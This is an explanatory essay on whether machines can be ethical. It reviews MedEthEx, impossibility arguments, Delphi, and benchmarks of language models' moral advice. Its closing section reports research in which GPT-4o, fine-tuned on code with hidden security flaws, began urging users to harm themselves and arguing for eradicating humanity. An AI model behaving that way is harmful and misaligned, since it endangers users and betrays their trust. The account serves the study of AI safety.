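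Even that job is less limited than it looks. A relief robot that gives each household four bottles of water will eventually meet a man who asks for twelve. He may be planning to sell them, or he may have taken in the two families next door. A duty of fairness favours refusing him in the first case and giving him the water in the second, but the robot can't tell from the duty alone which case it is in.

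## Arguments that a general ethical machine is impossible

Moor's objection doesn't show that a general ethical machine is impossible, because a machine might acquire common sense. Other critics think the obstacle is something other than knowledge. Some argue that a machine can't always compute the right answer, or can't always compute it in time. Others argue that no one can guarantee a machine's good behaviour, or that a machine can't be a moral agent at all.

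MedEthEx is a useful test of these arguments. In all 18 cases of refused treatment, it gives the answers the Andersons believed ethicists accept, so any argument that implies it couldn't do this must be wrong. Anyone who argues that MedEthEx is possible but a general ethical machine is not has to explain the relevant difference between them.

### The halting problem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. Contrary then runs for ever if the result is yes and stops if it is no. Given its own text, Contrary would therefore do the opposite of what the checker predicted.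 The checker would be wrong about Contrary, so it can't exist.

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses this result against explicit ethical agents that infer their principles from examples. The argument has five steps:

1. Moral reasoning can be written as an algorithm. Passamonti assumes this without trying to prove it.
2. A moral question then asks whether an action has some moral property, such as being permissible, and whether it is consistent with the agent's earlier moral commitments.
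3. A moral agent must answer such questions in every situation and in the time available. An agent that fails to decide, and lets events take their course, is not acting morally.
4. Because of the halting problem, no "Moral Checking Machine" can tell in advance whether the agent will reach a decision or calculate for ever.
5. Nobody can therefore guarantee that the agent will always decide, so it is not a moral agent.

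Passamonti's example is a military drone committed to destroying military targets, minimising collateral damage and respecting international law. It has already locked on to an air base when civilians gather beside the aircraft, and it must decide again whether to strike. If its calculation never ends, it will hit the base without having decided to kill the civilians. Passamonti does not claim that all the drone's decisions would be incomputable, and leaves open whether the argument applies to machines whose designers write in the principles.

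Turing's theorem does not support the fourth step. It shows that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will finish, but people can often prove that a particular program will. MedEthEx finishes after at most 24 comparisons, because it compares three duty differences with the minimums in four clauses for each of two options. It is also an explicit ethical agent that learned its principle from examples, so Passamonti's argument is supposed to cover it.

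A program doesn't need a readable rule to be sure of finishing. Guarini's neural network has none, but it always finishes, as MedEthEx does, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each phrase it receives. This answers a reply Passamonti might make, that MedEthEx escapes the problem because people can read its rule, whereas the knowledge in most learning systems is inscrutable. The danger of never finishing comes from steps that a program may repeat without limit, and designers can avoid or cap those steps.

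A cap on running time would also work for the drone. Nobody can build a checker that determines, for every program, whether it will ever finish, but running a program for two seconds shows whether it finishes in that time. If the drone has not reached a verdict by then, a timer can make it abort.

Michael Anderson relied on the same idea when he suggested that a machine facing two conflicting duties could choose either once it ran out of time. In the interview with Anderson and colleagues, he also recalled that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had told Susan Anderson, "Ethics is what you do when you run out of time."

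His suggestion to pick an option at random works when the duties are so evenly balanced that either choice is defensible. But the drone's calculation might be unfinished for some other reason, and a random choice could then kill the civilians. The designers therefore need to choose a default, which is itself a moral decision, because aborting spares the civilians but leaves the aircraft free to attack somebody else.

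Passamonti says that a human operator would always reach a decision, even if it was only to carry on. This is hard to square with the first step of the argument, that moral reasoning is an algorithm. If it is, people run one when they reason morally, and the halting problem applies to them too. If it doesn't apply to people because their thinking is not computation, Passamonti needs to show that. In practice, people stop deliberating because they get tired or somebody interrupts them. Some freeze, and an operator who freezes while the drone flies on hasn't decided anything either.

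### A moral question that no algorithm can always answer

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, have a better argument, because they make the undecidable question part of the moral problem. In their example, an engineer with a criminal past delivers software for controlling a railway switch. A robot should keep her in custody if the software would ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and otherwise release her and let her install it. The robot can read all the code, and one of the two options is clearly right, yet no algorithm can find the right option for every program she might deliver.

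The proof reduces the halting problem to the problem of judging switch software. For any program and input, the engineer can write software that receives a signal of some length *n*, runs the program on that input for *n* steps, and directs the train at the workers only if the program has finished by then. Her software is dangerous if the program ever finishes, and safe if it runs for ever. A robot that judged all such software correctly would therefore have solved the halting problem. Requiring the switch software to be fast would not help, because it already finishes quickly on every signal.

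A timer can end the robot's deliberation, but the verdict could still be wrong. The argument does show that no machine can be morally infallible. But a general ethical machine only has to reach defensible verdicts, and one is available here. Englert and colleagues themselves recommend that manufacturers of intelligent machines supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. The robot could refuse to install anything without such a proof and let the engineer go home. It would turn away some safe software, which is reasonable when lives are at stake. The thought experiment excludes this solution by allowing only two options.

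The argument does not affect MedEthEx, because none of the 18 cases requires predicting everything an arbitrary program might do. A general ethical machine could need to make such a prediction, most likely when judging another machine, but so could a person. Englert and colleagues do not say whether a person would do better.

### Too many plans to compare

A question can have a computable answer that takes far too long to compute. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as *n*<sup>2</sup> or *n*<sup>3</sup>. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, examined problems from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, found that most are intractable, and concluded that "perfect moral machines are impossible".

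One source of difficulty is that actions combine. Suppose a care robot can bring a resident her medicine, fetch a nurse, ring the resident's daughter or charge its battery. It can do any number of these things, each at most once. It can't score them separately and add up the results, because ringing the daughter may do no good unless a nurse has seen the resident first. Order also matters, because bringing the medicine before the nurse arrives might be harmful if the nurse would have changed the dose.

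With four tasks to choose from, there are 4 plans with one task, 4 × 3 = 12 with two, 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 with three and another 24 with all four, for a total of 64. With ten tasks to choose from, there are 9,864,100 plans. With 20, there are about 6.6 × 10<sup>18</sup>, and a computer that evaluated a billion plans a second would need about 210 years to evaluate them all.

This count assumes that the robot knows at once how good each plan would be. A real robot would have to predict each plan's results from incomplete information while the situation changed. Stenseke cites proofs that some planning problems of this kind are undecidable when they have no time limit.

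But the robot doesn't need to find the best plan. A nurse with ten things to do deals with the most urgent one and then looks again, instead of comparing nearly ten million sequences. The Andersons' care robot works in much the same way, ranking six single actions instead of the 1,956 plans it could make from them. It will sometimes do worse as a result. For example, it can use up its battery on small requests and be unable to help when somebody falls.

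Stenseke accepts that small problems cause no trouble and that many intractable problems have good approximate solutions. However, an approximation needs its own moral justification. If the best plan is worth 100 and the best one the robot can find in time is worth 50, someone has to decide whether 50 is good enough. For some problems, such as estimating probabilities in a large network of causes, even approximation can be intractable in the worst case.

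All this makes a general ethical machine harder to build, but it rules out only a perfect one. Stenseke himself advises developers to aim for the best that limited resources allow. He also argues that a moral theory should not demand calculations that the agents meant to follow it cannot perform. If a nurse has no duty to find the best of 6.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> plans, it is hard to see why a robot would have that duty.

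MedEthEx avoids the problem because it compares only two options. The difficulty increases with the number of options, so there is no definite point at which a limited domain becomes too large.

Stenseke describes the "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that if every possible pattern of right answers were equally likely, no learning method would do better than any other on cases it had not seen. There were 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384 possible ways to answer the 14 cases that MedEthEx was not trained on, and the four training cases alone give no reason to prefer any of them. The program succeeded largely because its clauses had a built-in assumption of dominance, which suited cases of refused treatment.

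So these theorems show only that a machine can't learn ethics from examples alone. A general ethical machine would also need assumptions that hold for refused treatments, broken promises and jokes about a resident's fall. Stenseke thinks justifying such assumptions is the real problem for moral machine learning.

### Better odds but no guarantee

In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, Brundage (2014) argued that machine ethics may make good behaviour more likely in some situations but can't guarantee it. His reasons were the nature of ethics, the limits on what any agent can compute, and the complexity of the world.

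This is awkward for Michael Anderson, who doubted that people would accept autonomous systems without a guarantee of ethical behaviour. An explicit rule allows a limited guarantee. It can be proved from the 18 cases that MedEthEx never advises a doctor to challenge a refusal that the doctor has described as fully autonomous. But the proof doesn't cover whether the doctor described the refusal correctly, as the case of the widow with the failing heart valve shows. Brundage's point therefore applies to the narrow demonstration as much as to a general machine. If the lack of a complete guarantee made a machine a failure, both MedEthEx and human doctors would fail by the same standard.

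Designers can sometimes extend the limited kind of guarantee. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) starts from Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result from halting to every non-trivial property of what programs do. The theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every AI model, whether its outputs meet a given standard. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build the desired property into a system's design and ensure that the system always halts, instead of checking an arbitrary model afterwards.

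Programming languages already do something similar. As *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) explains, they restrict how people may write programs so that a compiler can verify certain properties before a program runs, and this reliability requires giving up some flexibility. An ethical machine would lose flexibility in the same way. The easiest machines to verify are those in limited domains, with a short list of options and a fixed set of inputs.

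Without a guarantee, the number of decisions matters. Suppose a care robot makes a defensible choice 99.9 per cent of the time, which may well be better than human carers do. Ten thousand such robots, each making 100 decisions a day, would still make 1,000 bad decisions daily. They would also share the same faults, whereas 10,000 carers would make more varied mistakes. This is a good reason to supervise the robots closely, but it doesn't show that such machines are impossible.

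Brundage added that machine ethics would not be enough to ensure good social outcomes even if somebody solved all its technical problems. One reason is that people may not want ethical machines. Englert and colleagues predicted that the most powerful users of autonomous weapons might prefer machines that test the limits of the law. They also feared that a government could excuse a war crime as a mathematically unavoidable exception. That would misuse the theorem, which doesn't show that any particular killing was unavoidable.

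### Standing behind a verdict

Being moral may involve more than finding the right answer. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, makes this case with ideas from the philosopher Raimond Gaita and a story about Adam, whose father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. With intensive treatment, Zack will probably live for another ten years in poorer health. Without it, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who has argued for most of his career that people should do what is best for the greatest number, but Adam loves him and doesn't want him to die. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps well that night.

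Sparrow calls this a caricature of moral reasoning. Nobody would object if Adam used an app to work out his mortgage payments or let a good mechanic decide how to fix his car, because any competent person could settle those questions for him. But Adam has to make the decision about Zack himself. If he regrets it, he will feel remorse for what he did, however good the advice was.

Sparrow also thinks the value of moral advice depends on who gives it. People rightly listen to someone who has faced a similar choice, speaks seriously and stands behind what they say. A machine has no life experience to show that it understands what is at stake, and no face or body to show whether it is sincere. Its own choices would also not be moral decisions in Sparrow's sense, because it could not feel remorse for them.

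Adam's shallowness doesn't make the app's answer wrong, though he does seem to have let himself off too lightly. Sparrow holds that moral questions have right and wrong answers, and he accepts that a machine's choices can have better or worse consequences and show people more or less respect.

Cave, Nyrup and colleagues (2018), in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics*, distinguish three things people might want from an ethical machine: acceptable behaviour, reasoning about ethical problems in the modest sense of processing information to solve them, and moral responsibilities or rights. Sparrow's argument is strong against a machine with responsibilities, but a general ethical machine needs only the first two.

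Some critics will object that the modest kind is too weak. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that weak notions of machine ethics may count a machine as "having an ethics" when it does nothing people would normally consider sufficient, while strong notions may describe no existing machine. Cave and colleagues avoid this by asking how hard the ethical problem is, given what the machine starts with. A device that offers insulin whenever a patient's blood sugar reaches a set level solves hardly any ethical problem, even if it has to estimate the level from video. The Andersons' program had to infer from examples when a patient's health outweighs his autonomy, and Cave and colleagues count this as a significant ethical problem.

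MedEthEx fails Sparrow's standard as completely as a general machine would, since it can't feel remorse about even one patient. His argument therefore gives no reason to think that a machine can reach good verdicts about refused treatments but not about other ethical questions. Sparrow comes closest to denying that a machine can reach good verdicts at all when he says that there is no such thing as ethical expertise and no body of ethical truths on which a machine could be trained. Yet four verdicts were enough to train MedEthEx. Sparrow could call the result an imitation of ethics, but that may not matter to a patient whose doctor gets the right advice.

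Sparrow's argument is more troubling for ethical advisers. A doctor who follows MedEthEx without thinking is in Adam's position. Sparrow allows that some advice, such as an explanation of expected utility, is worth the same whoever gives it, and a rule that doctors can read and question seems to be of that kind. But a man who wonders whether to forgive his dying brother may want to hear from somebody who has had to make that choice, and a machine can't offer him that, however good its answer.

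### Where the rules come from

Patrick Hew (2014), in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, begins with the example of a mousetrap, which detects a mouse and closes without anyone's help. Nobody praises or blames the mousetrap, because people supplied the rule it follows. From this, Hew develops a test that traces who supplied a system's rules, then who supplied the mechanism that produced those rules, and so on. If every such chain ends with people outside the system, the system is not a moral agent and those people keep all the responsibility for what it does.

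Learning doesn't help a machine pass. MedEthEx learned its clauses, but people wrote the learning program and supplied the verdicts. Hew argued that machine-learning systems in general change their rules using a program that itself stays as a programmer wrote it. Putting more machines between people and the final product makes no difference either. If a machine builds a machine that builds a mousetrap, the mousetrap deserves no more praise and the people who started the process are no less responsible. A machine might pass if it could rewrite even the parts of itself that do the rewriting, but Hew thought this was beyond foreseeable technology.

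According to Hew, an adult in her right mind passes the test because she helps supply her own rules. It is not obvious why this is true of her and not of a learning machine, since she didn't choose the genes or the upbringing that shaped how she learns. A Venus flytrap also passes, even though it follows much the same rule as a mousetrap, because its rule came from evolution rather than from a person. Hew can reply that passing the test is necessary for moral agency but not sufficient. Even so, the flytrap example suggests that the test is better at identifying the people responsible for a machine than at showing what the machine lacks.

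Hew applies the test to one of the Andersons' early machines and concludes that it is not a moral agent "regardless of how well it performs". The Andersons could agree, because they set out to build explicit ethical agents, not full ones. In the 2021 interview, Susan Anderson said people don't need to worry about respecting machines' autonomy until machines show the qualities of full ethical agents.

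Hew's conclusion matters most when something goes wrong. If EthEl fails to report a missed dose and the patient dies, the family can hold the robot's builders, trainers or installers responsible. They could do the same if the robot's principle covered every part of life.

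## Language models as moral advisers without a fixed domain

A doctor who consults MedEthEx has to decide whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous before the program can help. With a language model, the doctor can just describe the patient. If told about the widow with the failing heart valve, a model might reply that she seems to want the operation, that her daughter may be putting pressure on her, and that the doctor should see her alone. Nobody has supplied duty scores, a list of duties or a pair of options. The same model will discuss problems outside medicine, such as a broken promise or a neighbour's fence.

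Using a language model as a moral adviser without a fixed domain changes the argument that success in one domain can extend to all domains. Two of its premises, that people can combine the rules for separate domains and that a finite list of graded duties can describe any case, concern the Andersons' method and may be unnecessary for a language model. The premise that a machine can find the scores for itself becomes the broader claim that a machine can identify what matters in a situation. Language models provide far more evidence about that claim than the Andersons' programs did. The premise about agreed answers remains, because people still need some standard for training a model or judging its advice.

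### Delphi

The Allen Institute for AI released an early system of this kind, Delphi, in October 2021. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe taking a language model already trained on ordinary text and common-sense questions and training it further on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, which they called the Commonsense Norm Bank. Many of the situations came from Reddit, and paid crowdworkers, mostly white and American, supplied the judgments.

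Delphi takes a short description and returns a short verdict. It labels helping a friend as good, but helping a friend spread fake news as bad. It labels killing a bear as wrong, killing it to save a child as okay, and killing it to please a child as wrong. No ethicist had to name the child's safety as a feature or say how it should affect the verdict on the killing.

A journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), appeared four years later. It reports that Delphi's answers to new examples from the Norm Bank matched crowdworkers' judgments 92.8 per cent of the time. The general-purpose models GPT-3 and GPT-4, given no examples to learn from, matched them 60.2 and 79.5 per cent of the time.

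Delphi needed little moral instruction to do fairly well. On an automatic version of the test, it reached 93.2 per cent accuracy after training on the whole Norm Bank and 86.9 per cent after training on a thousandth of it, about 1,700 judgments. Much of its ability therefore seems to have come from its earlier training on text and common-sense questions. This partly answers Michael Anderson's worry that ethics has too little data for deep learning.

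But the test examples came from the same collection as the training examples, so the 92.8 per cent is evidence only about new cases similar to those in training. Small changes in wording could produce strange results. Delphi judged practising the drums okay at noon and at 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It condemned genocide, yet found it okay "if it creates jobs". Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi found it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children but wasteful to spend $15 billion.

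MedEthEx can also reverse its advice when one score changes by one point, but a person can find the threshold in its rule, see which training case produced it and argue about it. Nobody chose 12:30 as the time when drumming becomes rude in Delphi's answers, and a person can find such a threshold only by asking Delphi repeated questions.

Jiang and colleagues looked for prejudice more systematically. They combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers failed to affirm 1.3 per cent of the statements, or about 105, including 6 per cent of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said that people *should have* each right, the overall figure fell to 0.2 per cent. Delphi may have treated the original statements as descriptions of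 the world, which would make some of its answers accurate, since some groups are denied these rights in practice.

### Describing opinion and giving advice

Delphi's main academic critics would have objected to it even if it had been more accurate. Talat, Blix and colleagues argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that Delphi's developers claimed to describe people's moral opinions but had built a machine that tells people what is right. In a later version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), they called such systems "unsafe at any accuracy".

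One of their reasons was that the Norm Bank mixes moral judgments with advice about health and religion, so Delphi classes drinking soy milk as bad if you are allergic to soy. Another was that a model trained on such judgments can at best reproduce what one population thought at one time, whereas ethics changes because people dispute what most others accept. They also objected that nobody can hold Delphi to account for a bad verdict.

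In a revised version of their 2021 paper, Jiang and colleagues replied that the World Values Survey has reported people's moral opinions since 1981 without telling anyone to adopt them, and that Delphi's answers can be read the same way. They do not endorse using Delphi to make decisions. Talat and colleagues had also objected that conflicting judgments can't yield a consistent ethical system. Jiang and colleagues answered that moral philosophers routinely use reflective equilibrium to work from conflicting intuitions towards consistent principles.

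The comparison with a survey is weak. A survey gives percentages and identifies who took part, so a reader can see that a third of the respondents disagreed. Delphi returns only "It's wrong". The reply about consistency is better, but it defends a process in which somebody compares conflicting judgments and revises some of them. Delphi begins that process but has no step for the comparison or revision. Rawls also wanted the judgments to come from informed people with nothing to gain by the verdict, and the Norm Bank's crowdworkers did not have to meet that condition.

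Susan Anderson's views count against Delphi for a different reason. In the 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues, she objected to AI researchers' habit of trying to reproduce human values, saying "We are not ideal beings!" She wanted applied ethicists to supply the verdicts because they have expertise that other people lack.

### Yes, no and doing nothing

Wording continued to matter in later models. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked a range of models to advise on realistic dilemmas or to predict what people would decide. In one of the two experiments described in their preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans considered 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted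 with the greater good. When a moral rule conflicted with better overall results, they usually favoured doing nothing, more strongly than people did.

An experiment with another 490 people found the same preference for inaction. It also found that every model except GPT-4o was biased toward answering "no", so the advice could depend on how somebody phrased the question.

In MedEthEx's dilemma, a doctor whose patient has refused treatment could ask either "Should I try again to change his mind?" or "Should I accept his refusal?" A model that tends to answer no will lean towards leaving the patient alone if asked the first question and towards persuading him if asked the second. MedEthEx can't make this mistake, because swapping the options only reverses the signs of the differences between them.

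The preference for inaction would be harder to notice. Accepting a refusal means doing nothing more, and it is the right answer in 11 of the 18 cases, so an adviser that always recommended it would score 61 per cent without considering the patient.

Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas are difficult, and where both options are defensible, a model that changes its answer has not necessarily given bad advice. But the change does show that something other than the merits of the case can decide its answer. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the two biases persisted in more naturalistic dilemmas, where the human participants showed neither, so they do not seem to be an effect of artificial examples.

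Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as slight as renaming "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments could not be upheld. This applies to favourable findings too, which is a reason for caution about *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2025), which put dilemmas about driverless cars to 52 models. The commercial models and the larger open ones came fairly close to human preferences, such as saving people before animals, but updating a model did not necessarily bring it closer, so a hospital that tested one version could not assume that the next would be at least as good.

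In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet occasionally declined to judge, replying that an AI has no moral preferences. The researchers then sent a standard request to choose one of the options and recorded the choice. These refusals resemble the Andersons' policy of leaving disputed questions to people, but they offer little protection if the model answers when asked a second time.

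### Advice that people like

People often think highly of the moral advice language models give. In 2024 the psychologist Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave the same ethical questions to GPT-4 and to undergraduates, then showed the answers to a representative sample of 299 American adults without saying who had written them. The readers rated GPT-4's answers higher on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*. When the researchers revealed that a computer had written some of the answers, people could identify those answers more often than chance, perhaps because they were better.

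GPT-4 thus passed Colin Allen's comparative test, but the Andersons wanted a comparison with a trained ethicist. Maximilian Maier, one of Cheung's co-authors, told PsyPost about another study in which people rated models' advice slightly above an expert ethicist's. He mentioned it as a warning, because models are good at giving answers that "superficially appear compelling".

Such ratings show that the advice persuades the public, which matters if people are going to follow it. They are much weaker evidence that the advice is right. Moor thought a robot's justifications would be the best evidence of its competence in ethics, but he was writing before machines could produce fluent justifications for almost anything. A reader who sees one good answer can't tell that the model would have argued equally well for the opposite if the question had been phrased differently.

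### Marking the reasons

Experts can judge a model's reasons more strictly than the public does. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 dilemmas from 16 areas of life, including health care, education and business. In 59 per cent of them the model advises a person, and in the rest it has to decide what it would do itself. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 marking criteria for each dilemma. A criterion might require the model to notice that a certain person could be hurt, or penalise it for recommending something illegal. The experts gave each criterion a weight from −3 to +3.

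The criteria reward good reasoning, whichever option it supports. To check this, the developers asked two groups of experts to argue for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two groups' arguments had similar average scores, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. The Andersons' program could not learn from cases on which ethicists disagree. The criteria avoid this problem because the experts need to agree only on what a good answer should consider.

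The developers then tested 14 models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors. Another model marked their "thinking traces", the working that a model writes before its final answer. On average, the traces met these proportions of the criteria:

| What the criteria cover | Average of 14 models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81% | 72% and 86% |
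| Setting out the reasoning clearly | 54% | 32% and 71% |
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 53% | 32% and 69% |
| Giving practical help | 50% | 27% and 71% |
| Weighing the considerations against one another | 48% | 27% and 65% |

The figure for identifying considerations is the most relevant to whether a machine can find what matters. Some omissions were serious. For example, in a dilemma about using AI for mental health care, Gemini 2.5 Flash overlooked the patients. But the models found about half of the considerations the experts had listed, without having a list of features to choose from. The experts' own arguments also scored well below 1, although those scores are weighted and not directly comparable with the percentages in the table.

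The figure is low for weighing, which is the task that MedEthEx's rule performs. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, sometimes planned a balanced analysis of several ethical frameworks without reaching a concrete step. A rule that specifies when harm outweighs autonomy avoids this vagueness, though it can still be wrong.

The models' scores on the test had almost no correlation with their scores in mathematics, coding or general knowledge, and the largest model in a family was often not the best. This may be partly because smaller models write out more of their working, which gives the marker more to reward. The test's developers could see only a summary of the working for several commercial models, which may have lowered those models' scores.

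### Back to medical ethics

Tests in medical ethics come closest to the Andersons' original domain. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten open models 400 new clinical dilemmas and 400 general questions about medical ethics. The team had another model, Claude, write the dilemmas from real cases, then checked them by hand. Each model answered without any ethical policy and under each of three written ones: the American Medical Association's principles, the World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health, and a short instruction to do no harm first. The other nine models rated every answer from 0 to 2 on twelve criteria, three for each of Beauchamp and Childress's principles.

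Without a policy, the models averaged 1.89 for beneficence on the clinical dilemmas, 1.64 for autonomy and only 1.36 for justice, the principle the Andersons left out. These are high marks for models most of which have far fewer resources behind them than the leading commercial ones. But the scores measure attention to each principle in the answers, not whether the right one was put first, so an answer could in theory get full marks on all four without saying which should give way.

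The WHO guidance, one of the written policies, gave eight of the ten models their best overall score on the clinical dilemmas. But it reduced the score of Llama-3-8B, a small model, from 1.57 to 1.25, and its autonomy score from 1.52 to 1.26, even though the guidance stresses autonomy. It slightly improved the same model's results on the general questions.

The instruction to do no harm had equally odd results. On the clinical dilemmas, it raised the score for avoiding harm in only five of the ten models, though anyone reading it would have expected it to make them more careful about harm. It lowered that score in four models and left one unchanged, and it lowered the score for autonomy in eight. Many of these changes are tiny, and the models that did the rating may share the faults of the models they rated.

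Yang and colleagues recommend choosing a policy for each model by testing, and rejecting any policy that lowers a principle's score by more than 0.1. This is sensible engineering, and it also implies that people can't predict how a model will behave by reading the principles they have given it.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) uses 50 clinical dilemmas, each checked by two physicians, to estimate how much priority physicians and models give to each of the four principles, based on their choices. The leading models differed considerably from one another. Like the Andersons, the researchers infer a principle from verdicts, but an overall priority works rather like a weight, and no set of weights fits the Andersons' four training cases when they are scored on the Andersons' own scale. A model could have the same average priorities as a good doctor and still override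 the infection patient's refusal.

Real consultations also involve more than one question. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests Japanese models over several turns of conversation, and its marking scheme covers violations of the patient's right to refuse treatment.

### What the tests leave out

The table compares the main studies by how far they go beyond familiar cases and by what they measure.

| Study | Range of cases | What it measures |
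|---|---|---|
| Delphi (Jiang and colleagues) | New cases similar to the training cases | Agreement with crowdworkers |
| Cheung and colleagues | Set dilemmas of several kinds | Agreement with the public, and consistency |
| *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* | One field, driverless cars | Agreement with the public |
| GPT-4 and students (Neuroscience News) | Set ethical questions | How good the reasons seem to the public |
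| *MoReBench* | Many fields, with two options in each dilemma | Quality of reasons, by experts' criteria |
| Yang and colleagues | New cases in one field | Quality of answers, as rated by other models |
| *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* | New cases in one field | Priorities behind decisions, compared with physicians' |

None of these studies measures how a model acts. Even when a *MoReBench* dilemma makes the model the decision-maker, the model only writes about what it would do.

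None of them is fully open-ended either, because each begins with a description somebody has written. A description of the widow might mention that she asked twice when she could lift a small child. Whoever wrote that sentence had already noticed the detail, and a model reading ten sentences has a much easier task than a doctor who has an hour of conversation, a medical record and three other patients. Talat and colleagues make a related point about Delphi, citing an experiment in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality and on paper.

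The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the premise about finding what matters. A language model can usually find many of the relevant considerations in a competent description of almost any situation, without a list of duties. That is a large advance on working from ten yes-or-no facts. These tests don't measure whether a model can notice the considerations before anybody has described them.

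### Can a stated reason replace a rule?

By the Andersons' standard, a language model lacks a principle that people can inspect and that demonstrably produces its verdicts. When MedEthEx advises a doctor to try again, the harm clause causes the advice, and anyone can check this by changing a score and working out the new answer by hand. When a language model's output gives a patient's false beliefs as the reason for another conversation, that explanation is more text from the same network that produced the advice.

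Cheung and colleagues' results show why this matters. If a model answers no because of how the question was phrased, its explanation will presumably mention the patient's rights or welfare and leave out the phrasing. That explanation may be a good argument even though it isn't why the model answered no.

*MoReBench* offers only weak support for judging a model's advice by reading its working. Models with better working tended to give better final answers when the scores were adjusted for length (a correlation of 0.47), but with only 14 models this could easily be chance. Without the adjustment, the correlation was only 0.21. Both figures also compare the average quality of each model's working and answers, so they can't show whether a particular answer followed from the working above it.

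A defender of language models can reply that people are no better. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* notes that physicians' decisions also diverge from their stated priorities. Nobody can inspect a doctor's reasoning clause by clause either, yet patients rely on doctors despite both problems.

How far the reply succeeds depends on what people want the reason for. A doctor advised about the widow can check the reason by talking to her alone and finding out whether her daughter has pressured her. If she has, that is a good reason to ask the widow again, whatever caused the model to produce it. For a careful user of an ethical adviser, a stated reason can largely substitute for an inspectable principle.

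A robot that acts alone differs from an adviser because nobody checks its reason before it acts. People then want to know what it will do next time, and a reason that didn't produce the last action is a poor guide to the next. The Andersons' principle could be used both to check advice and to predict a robot's actions.

Jiang and colleagues tried to combine the approaches in Delphi-Hybrid. The system breaks a description into parts, collects Delphi's verdict on each part and on several rewordings, and adds verdicts from explicit rules such as "do not kill". It then searches for the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. Delphi alone gave a neutral verdict on "mass genocide for greater good", while the hybrid gave a negative one. A person can also see which of the collected verdicts the hybrid overruled. It was 3.7 per cent more accurate than Delphi on morally charged questions designed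 to cause errors, and 2 per cent less accurate on the Norm Bank.

The hybrid is a little like MedEthEx with a neural network in place of the health worker. People can inspect how the hybrid combines the verdicts, but not how it reached most of them or recognised that a killing was involved.

In 2021, Michael Anderson doubted that anyone could guarantee ethical behaviour from systems that learn in this way, and his doubt is still reasonable. Testing can show that a model rarely gives bad advice about cases like those in the test, but that result applies only to one version of the model and perhaps only to one way of phrasing the questions. Testing can't provide even the limited guarantee that MedEthEx offers about fully autonomous refusals.

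A hospital could restore that guarantee by adding a separate program that blocks any advice to challenge such a refusal. But someone would have to write a check like this for every kind of case that needed a guarantee, and the main appeal of the language model was that nobody had to list the cases in advance.

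## Whether moral training in one area carries over to others

Developers who can't list every case in advance have to hope that what a model learns from some cases will carry over to the rest. Researchers can test this by training a model on one kind of case and measuring how it behaves in unrelated kinds. The Andersons' programs could not be tested this way, because a person had to choose the duties and scores for an unrelated case before the programs could process it.

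### Flawed code and bad advice

In the best-known experiment, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that had a security flaw the answer did not mention. When they then asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence as a quick way to get money, or argued for eradicating humanity. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, which here means roughly malicious or harmful. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their work in 2026.

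Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on insecure code when the users in the examples had a good reason to request it, such as a class on computer security. The change therefore depended on whether the answers seemed to be deceiving somebody, as well as on the flaws in the code.

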